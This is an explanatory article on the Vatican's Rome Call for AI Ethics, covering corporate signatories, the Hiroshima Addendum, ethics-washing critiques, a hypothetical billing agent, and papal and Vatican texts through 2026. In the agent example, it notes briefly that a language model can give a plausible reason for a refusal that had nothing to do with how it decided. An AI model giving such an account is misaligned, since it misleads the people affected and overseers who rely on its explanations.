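IBM has published the closest thing to a public account of compliance. IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*, which covers the Hiroshima event, lists the company's AI ethics board, the governance tools in its watsonx platform and its openly released Granite models. It also cites the AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations that IBM co-founded in December 2023 to promote open AI development. IBM says Stanford rated the Granite models among the most transparent major models, which is useful because the rating comes from outside the company.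 But IBM published its Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018, two years before the Call existed, and it does not credit the Call with any of the later measures. The list is decent evidence that IBM takes AI ethics seriously, but it does very little to show that signing changed the company's conduct.

### The Hiroshima Addendum

The Call dates from 2020, before most people had used generative AI to write essays or make realistic pictures. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, which Benanti presented in July 2024, applies each of the six principles to this technology. It is less than a page long, and some of its entries add much more than others.

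On transparency, the Addendum requires that people can immediately recognise anything a machine has generated, whether text, image, sound, video or simulation. This differs from the original requirement that AI systems be explainable. A watermark that only special software can detect would not be enough on its own, because an ordinary user would not see it. The requirement does not settle mixed cases, such as a letter that a person drafted and a program polished.

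Under the entry on inclusion, AI tools should respect the world's cultures, traditions and languages. A chatbot that works well in English but badly in Swahili would not meet this standard, though the Addendum does not specify how large a difference is acceptable.

The Addendum renames the original principle of responsibility "accountability" and adds a fairly technical task. Citing misinformation during the pandemic and recent elections, it calls for standards to certify the source and authenticity of digital content, and for a reliable way to trace the origin and history of images, video and audio. For example, a camera could attach a signed record to a photograph, and editing programs could add each later change to it. Such a record would help prove that a photograph is real, which labels on AI-generated content can't do. But it works only if most devices and websites preserve it, so no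 signatory can make it work alone.

The impartiality principle now requires that generated content not perpetuate or amplify society's existing biases. A developer could unintentionally break this rule by training a model on old photographs in which nearly all the doctors are men.

The last two entries, on reliability and on security and privacy, give developers nothing specific to do. The Addendum calls for "special attention" to whether systems are reliable and robust, and states that protecting users is crucial given the power of these systems. It also calls on developers, suppliers and users to consider the technology's long-term effects on society and the environment, without mentioning energy use or any other measure.

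It is unclear which companies have accepted the Addendum. The organisers had announced that it would become an integral part of the Call, and *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*, from the US Catholic bishops' conference, also described it as an addendum to the Call itself. On that reading, anyone who signed after July 2024 accepted both texts. But neither the announcements for Qualcomm and Salesforce nor the conditions for joining mention it. Executives of Microsoft, IBM and Cisco spoke on the day Benanti presented it, but in the statements De Persis quotes, they refer only to the Call or to AI in general. The question matters most for Salesforce, because it sells the kind of product the Addendum is about.

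### An example: a customer-service agent

Suppose a company that has signed the Call sells an AI agent to an electricity supplier. The supplier uses it to talk to customers who are behind on their bills and to decide who may pay late. The table applies the Call and the Addendum to this agent. Neither text discusses such a case, so the middle column is an interpretation.

| Principle | What the company should do | What an outsider could check |
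|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Label each message as machine-made, and give refused customers the real reason | The label, but not whether the reason is the real one |
| Inclusion | Make the agent work in the languages customers speak, and for people who find screens difficult | Most of it, by trying the agent |
| Responsibility | Name someone who answers for its decisions, and keep records that trace each message to the agent | Whether a complaint reaches a person |
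| Impartiality | Make sure that customers' origin or way of writing does not affect how the agent treats them | Some of it, with many test enquiries |
| Reliability | Make sure that answers are consistent and match the supplier's terms | Much of it, by repeating questions |
| Security and privacy | Keep billing data away from intruders and other customers | Very little, unless data leaks |

When a language model explains a refusal, it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it decided. The company could avoid this by letting a fixed rule make the decision, such as allowing one late payment a year, and using the agent only to explain it. That would be algorethics in the Call's sense, because the safeguard is part of the design. But a customer reading the explanation still couldn't tell whether the rule or the agent had made the decision.

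Impartiality takes more work to test. A consumer group could send the agent 400 questions about paying late, half in fluent English and half in the English of a recent immigrant. If the agent offered a payment plan in response to 70 percent of the fluent questions and 60 percent of the others, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in thirty. With only 20 questions of each kind, chance could easily produce the same gap. The consumer group could test only the agent's general advice, since it would need real customers' accounts to test the agent's decisions.

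The Call's principle of responsibility covers both those who design AI and those who deploy it, but the electricity supplier may never have signed and could switch off the label to make the agent seem more human. The company could prevent this by making the label a condition of sale, and the Foundation could ask signatories to publish concrete commitments of this kind.

### Criticism of the Call, and the replies

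Critics soon complained that the Call gives companies credit without constraining them. Three days after the first signing, The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) pointed out that the six principles were already common in corporate AI ethics programmes, including Microsoft's own. It called for independent oversight and practical ways to apply the principles, and said that without legal restrictions, trusting companies to follow them would be "an act of blind faith". It also objected that the Call did not restrict risky technologies such as facial recognition. The Call does single out facial recognition as needing regulation, but the criticism is fair in that signatories did not agree to any limits on it themselves.

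Scholars call the general problem "ethics-washing". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes it as using the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. It cites Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, who said the Partnership on AI, to which Microsoft and IBM belonged, made recommendations on criminal justice that "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, puts more weight on reputation, arguing that ethics helps the company's image while product plans and release dates drive its decisions.

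Neither of these works discusses the Rome Call, and only part of the charge fits it well. The Call asks governments for more regulation, and its religious sponsors said in 2023 that voluntary measures were not enough, so it is hard to use it to argue that regulation is unnecessary. The point about reputation is stronger. Companies that sign get a ceremony with an archbishop, a press release and a place on the website, and Cisco's chief executive also met the pope. They get all of this before they have done anything to apply the principles.

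The most detailed criticism of the Call's text comes from the research director of AI and Faith, an interfaith group with a think tank on AI. In AI and Faith's *AI and Ethics*, the director compared the Call with statements from more than 30 other organisations and found over 40 categories of principle among them. The director judged the Call one of the briefer and less explanatory statements. The biggest gap was accountability, because the Call sets out no consequences for signatories that violate its principles. The European Commission's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI, by comparison, call for accessible ways to obtain redress when a system causes unjust harm.

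On its website, the Foundation now calls the responsibility principle "accountability", meaning that some person must answer for what a machine does. This does not address the criticism, which was about whether signatories must answer for breaking their promise.

The director also compared the principles to the commandment against working on the Sabbath, which does not define work. Rabbis later listed 39 categories of forbidden work and still apply them to new technologies. The Rome Call has no similar body of interpretation. This is perhaps the most useful criticism, because it suggests a remedy. The Foundation could publish rulings on hard cases, such as the electricity supplier's agent, without making the pledge legally binding. Some people connected with AI and Faith evidently support the Call as it is, since the RenAIssance Foundation's *Supporters* lists a member of the group's editorial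 board among its individual endorsers.

Benanti in effect replies that critics are judging the Call by the wrong standard. He compared it to Central Park in New York, where the city kept the land from developers and the park now adds value to everything around it. Companies may similarly gain more from an ethical foundation than from following the profit motive alone. But the comparison partly supports the critics, because New York acquired the land rather than relying on developers to leave it alone voluntarily.

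Benanti also said that the Call will have worked when "it can disappear and no-one notices it", because ethics will have become a normal part of development. This aim is reasonable but would be hard to confirm, since people would also stop noticing a pledge that companies had quietly ignored.

The companies have made more modest claims. Smith called the Call an important step in promoting a "thoughtful, respectful, and inclusive conversation", which falls well short of constraining Microsoft's products. Dario Gil of IBM told the January 2023 event that there was no "grand solution", only "a cocktail of answers", according to Catholic News Service. Gil's position is the easiest to defend, because a pledge can do some good alongside laws and technical standards even if it would achieve little alone, and employees or journalists can quote it when a company falls short. So far, the Call's critics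 have concentrated more on its wording than on what signatories do. The Next Web complained that companies with AI ethics programmes often lack transparency about their own operations. Its example was Microsoft's claim that advice from its AI ethics committee had cost it significant sales, which is hard to check without knowing which sales they were. But the article appeared only three days after Microsoft signed, so it doesn't show how the company behaved afterwards. Critics could investigate that more easily if the Foundation published the reports it already asks signatories to make.

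## How does the Call relate to what Popes Francis and Leo XIV have said about AI?

Pope Francis supported the Rome Call publicly and used its word "algorethics", but he agreed with its critics that more was needed, writing in 2023 that it was not enough to presume that developers would act ethically. He asked governments for a binding treaty on AI and later for a ban on some weapons, neither of which the Call requests. His successor, Leo XIV, has written an encyclical about AI and approved a Vatican commission on it, so the Call is now a smaller part of the Vatican's work on the subject than it was in 2020.

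### How much authority each document has

An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, and it has more authority than almost anything else he writes. Papal speeches and messages are also teaching, but usually have less authority. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops in the 1960s, told Catholics to judge how firmly a pope means something by the kind of document he uses, how often he repeats the point and how he words it. Vatican departments also issue doctrinal notes, which the pope approves but does not write in his own name.

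The Academy studies ethical questions and has no power to define what Catholics must believe. Catholics are therefore as free as anyone else to disagree with the Rome Call, and its force comes entirely from its signatories.

For signatories outside the Church, the Call can carry more weight than an encyclical. Suppose a Catholic hospital and a software company are working together on a program that decides which patients a doctor sees first. The hospital's managers have a religious reason to follow an encyclical on AI, whether or not the hospital has signed the Call. The company has no such reason, but if it has signed the Call, it has made a promise that customers and journalists can quote. Neither document legally binds either of them.

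### What Francis told the signatories

Francis discussed AI in several speeches and messages. Four of them show how he saw the Call, including two he prepared for its signing events.

| Text | Audience | Names the Call? | Uses "algor-ethics"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address of 10 January 2023 | The Jewish and Muslim signatories, Microsoft, IBM and FAO | Yes | Yes |
| World Day of Peace message for 2024 | Governments, religious leaders and the general public | No | Yes |
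| G7 address of 14 June 2024 | Heads of government | Yes | Yes |
| Message to Hiroshima, July 2024 | The religious leaders signing the Call | No | No |

The omission in the last row is a little surprising, since his audience had come to Hiroshima to sign the Call. But it probably doesn't mean much, because he commended their "initiative" and had mentioned the Call by name to the G7 less than four weeks earlier.

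Francis spoke most warmly of the Call in January 2023, when he thanked the Academy and the Foundation for promoting "a shared ethics" in *The life and future of a human being must not be left* (Francis, 2023). He called the growing number of signatories a significant step towards an understanding of human beings in the digital age based on ethics, education and law, which correspond to the Call's three parts. He hoped that algorethics would influence technical solutions as well as public debate.

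In the same address, Francis set a limit that is not among the Call's six principles. Using asylum seekers as his example, he said that a decision about a person's life and future must not "be entrusted to an algorithm". The principles concern how a system works, but Francis objected to using any system for this purpose. An immigration ministry's program would arguably satisfy the Call if it gave its reasons, treated all nationalities alike, kept data safe, made fewer mistakes than officials do and had a named official answerable for its results, but Francis would still have objected to it.

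A serious objection to his position is that officials can be tired or prejudiced. If the program made fewer mistakes, leaving the decision to them would mean wrongly sending more people back to danger. Francis did not answer this objection in January 2023, but he began to when he spoke to the G7 the following year.

### The request for a binding treaty

Each year the pope writes a message for the World Day of Peace, a Catholic observance on 1 January. Francis (2023) devoted the 2024 message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, to AI. He wrote that AI will do good only if people respect the values of "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". If equity means impartiality, these values cover five of the Call's six principles. He took the list from his March 2023 speech to the Minerva Dialogues, a Vatican meeting of technologists and church representatives, rather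 than from the Call.

The missing principle is responsibility, which he discussed at greater length elsewhere in the message. He warned that automated systems could hide who was responsible for a decision and let producers evade their obligations to the community. He therefore wanted society to strengthen or create bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people AI affects, whereas the Call has no such body.

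He then urged governments to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI. The Call asks only that new forms of regulation be encouraged. The organisers of the January 2023 signing had called for international rules in their joint declaration eleven months before Francis did, so both the pope and the Call's religious sponsors wanted stronger regulation than the Call asks for.

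The message also gives a practical reason for caution about algorithms in courts, banks and asylum offices: systemic errors multiply easily. A prejudiced official affects only the cases they handle, but a ministry that uses the same flawed program for every case repeats the flaw throughout the country. This only partly answers the case for automation, because a ministry can also correct a program everywhere at once, which it can't do with its staff.

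Francis did not name the Call in the message, but he used "algor-ethics" to mean the ethical development of algorithms and explained "ethics by design" in much the same way as the Call does. He wanted ethical considerations to enter at the start of research and continue through testing, production, distribution and marketing. His footnote for "algor-ethics" cites his address to the Academy on 28 February 2020, the day the Call was first signed.

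### The G7 and Hiroshima

Francis's most prominent endorsement of the Call came in June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a G7 summit. His speech, *An exciting and fearsome tool* (Francis, 2024), was addressed to the leaders of some of the countries best able to regulate AI. The Jesuit magazine America (2024) reported that he underlined his support for the Call while saying that "the onus is on politics" to create the conditions for AI to be used well. He read out only part of the five-page speech because of time limits, but the full text went into the official record, according to *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, from the US Catholic bishops' conference.

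The speech also contains his most developed argument about what people should not hand over to machines. He quoted it at length in the message Paglia read aloud for him in Hiroshima. *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (Francis, 2024) bases the argument on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being can also decide, which requires a practical evaluation of what is at stake. Francis connected this ability with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom.

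In the asylum seeker's case, a program could compare her account with thousands of earlier ones and find that it resembles those that officials judged false. That result would be a choice in Francis's sense. A decision would also involve asking whether her case differs from the earlier ones, what will happen to her if the program is wrong, and whether the ministry can justify that risk.

Francis's argument doesn't really depend on whether a program could account for the harm of a wrong refusal. He said that taking away people's ability to make decisions about their own lives would condemn humanity to "a future without hope", and that human dignity depends on humans keeping control over what AI programs choose. This is a moral claim about who should decide, and better software would not refute it. But it does less to show that an official's decision respects the asylum seeker's dignity more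 than a program's would, since the asylum seeker doesn't make the decision in either case.

Francis became more demanding about weapons within six months. In the World Day of Peace message, he asked for adequate and consistent human oversight of weapon systems. He then told the G7 that governments should reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", saying that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". He repeated this at Hiroshima and added that recognising the cultural riches of peoples and religions was key to regulating AI wisely.

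If "choose" has the same technical meaning in this rule as in the rest of the speech, the rule would forbid a drone from picking its victims even after a commander had decided to attack. It is still narrower than the Hiroshima Appeal's demand.

### Why he supported a voluntary pledge

Francis wanted binding law and did not trust good intentions to be enough. He still supported the Call, mainly because he thought governments could not legislate until there was some agreement. In January 2023 he described the Call as "a useful tool for a common dialogue" and mentioned human rights as a point where different views of the world can meet.

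He developed this idea for the G7. According to Independent Catholic News, he said that people who struggle to define a single set of global values can still find shared principles for resolving dilemmas, which cultures, religions, international organisations and large companies could all support. A Buddhist and a Catholic may disagree about whether there is a God and still agree that a bank should tell a customer why it refused her a loan. The Call's generality, which its critics consider a weakness, is useful for this purpose, though it also makes the Call a poor starting point for a law.

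Francis also allowed for pledges alongside a treaty. He wrote in the World Day of Peace message that regulation should encourage best practices and "individual or group initiatives" as well as prevent harm. On this view, the Call would not replace the law but would still be useful after governments had acted, perhaps as a way to ask companies to do more than the law requires.

### *Antiqua et Nova*

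*Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note the Vatican published in January 2025, three months before Francis died, treats the subject more fully. Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, wrote the note. The Academy, which had led the Vatican's work on the Call, was not one of them.

The note covers AI in education, health care, labour, social relations and war, and warns against lethal autonomous weapons, according to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*. It also applies subsidiarity to AI. Subsidiarity is the Catholic social principle that larger institutions should not take over decisions that smaller ones can make well. For example, a school could decide how its pupils use chatbots for homework, a national parliament could make rules for AI in hiring, and only something like autonomous weapons would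 need an international treaty.

Subsidiarity fills a gap in the Call, which addresses governments, companies and schools but gives little guidance on which of them should decide what. It also limits what the treaty Francis requested should cover, because a global agreement that settled every question about AI would leave local institutions with too little to do.

### Leo XIV's encyclical

Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution. He said that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

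Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers' rights to a just wage and to form associations. Signing on that date presents AI as a social question on the scale of industrial labour. None of the Call's six principles concerns wages or jobs, so a company could follow all of them while replacing most of its staff with AI.

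The encyclical and the Call both aim for technology that serves the common good and respects human dignity. Leo's warning about technology "detached from ethics and responsibility" is also close to the thinking behind algorethics. But he was concerned that such technology would make decisions about life and death "more rapid and impersonal" and make force seem an immediate and viable option, and the Call's principles do not address speed. An officer might receive a reliable, well-explained recommendation to strike but have only twenty seconds to consider it, too little time to use the explanation.

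Leo also went further on who should govern AI. According to the Arms Control Association, he called for a global effort to regulate it and urged governments, civil society and AI developers not to leave the main decisions to "the technology elites". The Call's promoters have long shared this worry, but they rely heavily on those elites, since they begin by asking the heads of large companies to sign. The two approaches are compatible as long as governments do not treat the companies' signatures as a reason to wait before regulating.

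The encyclical's main advantage over everything Francis said about AI is its higher rank. The commentary describes *Antiqua et Nova* as the ethical groundwork, and the encyclical as a leap that gives the subject the full weight of Catholic social teaching. A bishop or the head of a Catholic university can treat a pledge from the Academy as someone else's responsibility much more easily than they can an encyclical.

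### The Vatican commission on AI

The commission that Leo approved in May 2026 should help the Vatican put the encyclical into practice. Besides the Academy and the coordinating dicastery, its members are the departments for doctrine, for culture and education, and for communication, and the pontifical academies of sciences and of social sciences. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who used to lead the coordinating dicastery, leads its work.

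Its job is mostly to share information. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, members will keep each other informed about their research, talk to outside experts and help local churches deal with AI. They will also exchange information on policies for using AI inside the Holy See, the Church's central government. The Dicastery does not mention any power to regulate companies or monitor those that have signed the Call. Its announcement cites the encyclical repeatedly but does not mention the Rome Call.

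The Secretariat of State, which conducts the Vatican's diplomacy, takes part in the commission only as an observer. This suggests that the commission's main purpose is not to pursue the treaty Francis wanted, though the Secretariat can pursue the treaty without the commission.

### The Rome Declaration of July 2026

The Rome Declaration is a separate text from the Rome Call. Nobel laureates, former heads of state, scientists and religious leaders adopted it on 16 July 2026, at the end of a three-day assembly on AI and nuclear war. They signed it in Rome's city hall after two days of discussion at Castel Gandolfo, where the Vatican hosted them. Andrea Ciucci, a leading promoter of the Call and by then the Academy's chancellor, spoke at the final session, according to Independent Catholic News' *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. But the assembly took its inspiration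 from Leo's encyclical.

The Declaration is mostly about what governments should do. Its signatories want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons, new disarmament talks, and a smaller role for nuclear weapons. They also want to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless humans can monitor the process and stop it. The Call mentions neither nuclear weapons nor self-improving AI.

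Governments have wide latitude in interpreting the word "reckless". An air force that used AI to sort radar warnings, while a general kept the launch codes, could say that its use was careful. Inter Press Service's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* reports that Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, argued at the assembly that growing dependence on automated systems changes how armed forces operate even when a person officially makes the final decision. If the program has already chosen which warnings the general sees, he may have little freedom to decide. Francis's rule about asylum seekers has the same problem, since an official who approves every recommendation is not really making a decision.

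Romano Prodi, a former president of the European Commission, told the assembly that rivalry between the United States and China made real international regulation much harder. That rivalry is probably the main obstacle to the binding treaty that Francis requested. It is also the best practical argument for voluntary pledges in the meantime, though a pledge that most leading developers have not signed can't achieve much of what a treaty would.

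### Is the Call still the Vatican's main instrument on AI?

In the Call's early years, the pope and other Vatican bodies paid less attention to AI. USCCB's *AI* (2024), a news report from the US bishops' conference, said Francis had "only recently" made AI a central theme, four years after the Academy began promoting the Call. By then, the academies of sciences and of social sciences had also just brought industry leaders to the Vatican for a conference on AI and well-being.

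The Call is probably no longer the Vatican's main instrument on AI overall. Catholics who want to know what the Church teaches about AI will now turn to the encyclical, and the commission coordinates the Vatican's internal work. The Vatican can also reach leading developers without the Call, since experts from several of them went to Castel Gandolfo.

A company can sign the Call and make a promise in its own name, which it can't do with the papal texts or the commission. Qualcomm and Salesforce both signed after Leo's election, so companies evidently still see some value in it. The encyclical may make the Call more useful to Catholic hospitals and universities, which could sign it as a way to act on what Leo wrote.

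Whether the Call regains some of its former importance may depend on the commission. Its members could adopt the six principles for the Vatican's own use of AI and publish how they applied them, for example when an office used a program to translate documents or sort job applications. Companies would then have worked examples to follow. The Academy has a seat on the commission and could propose this.
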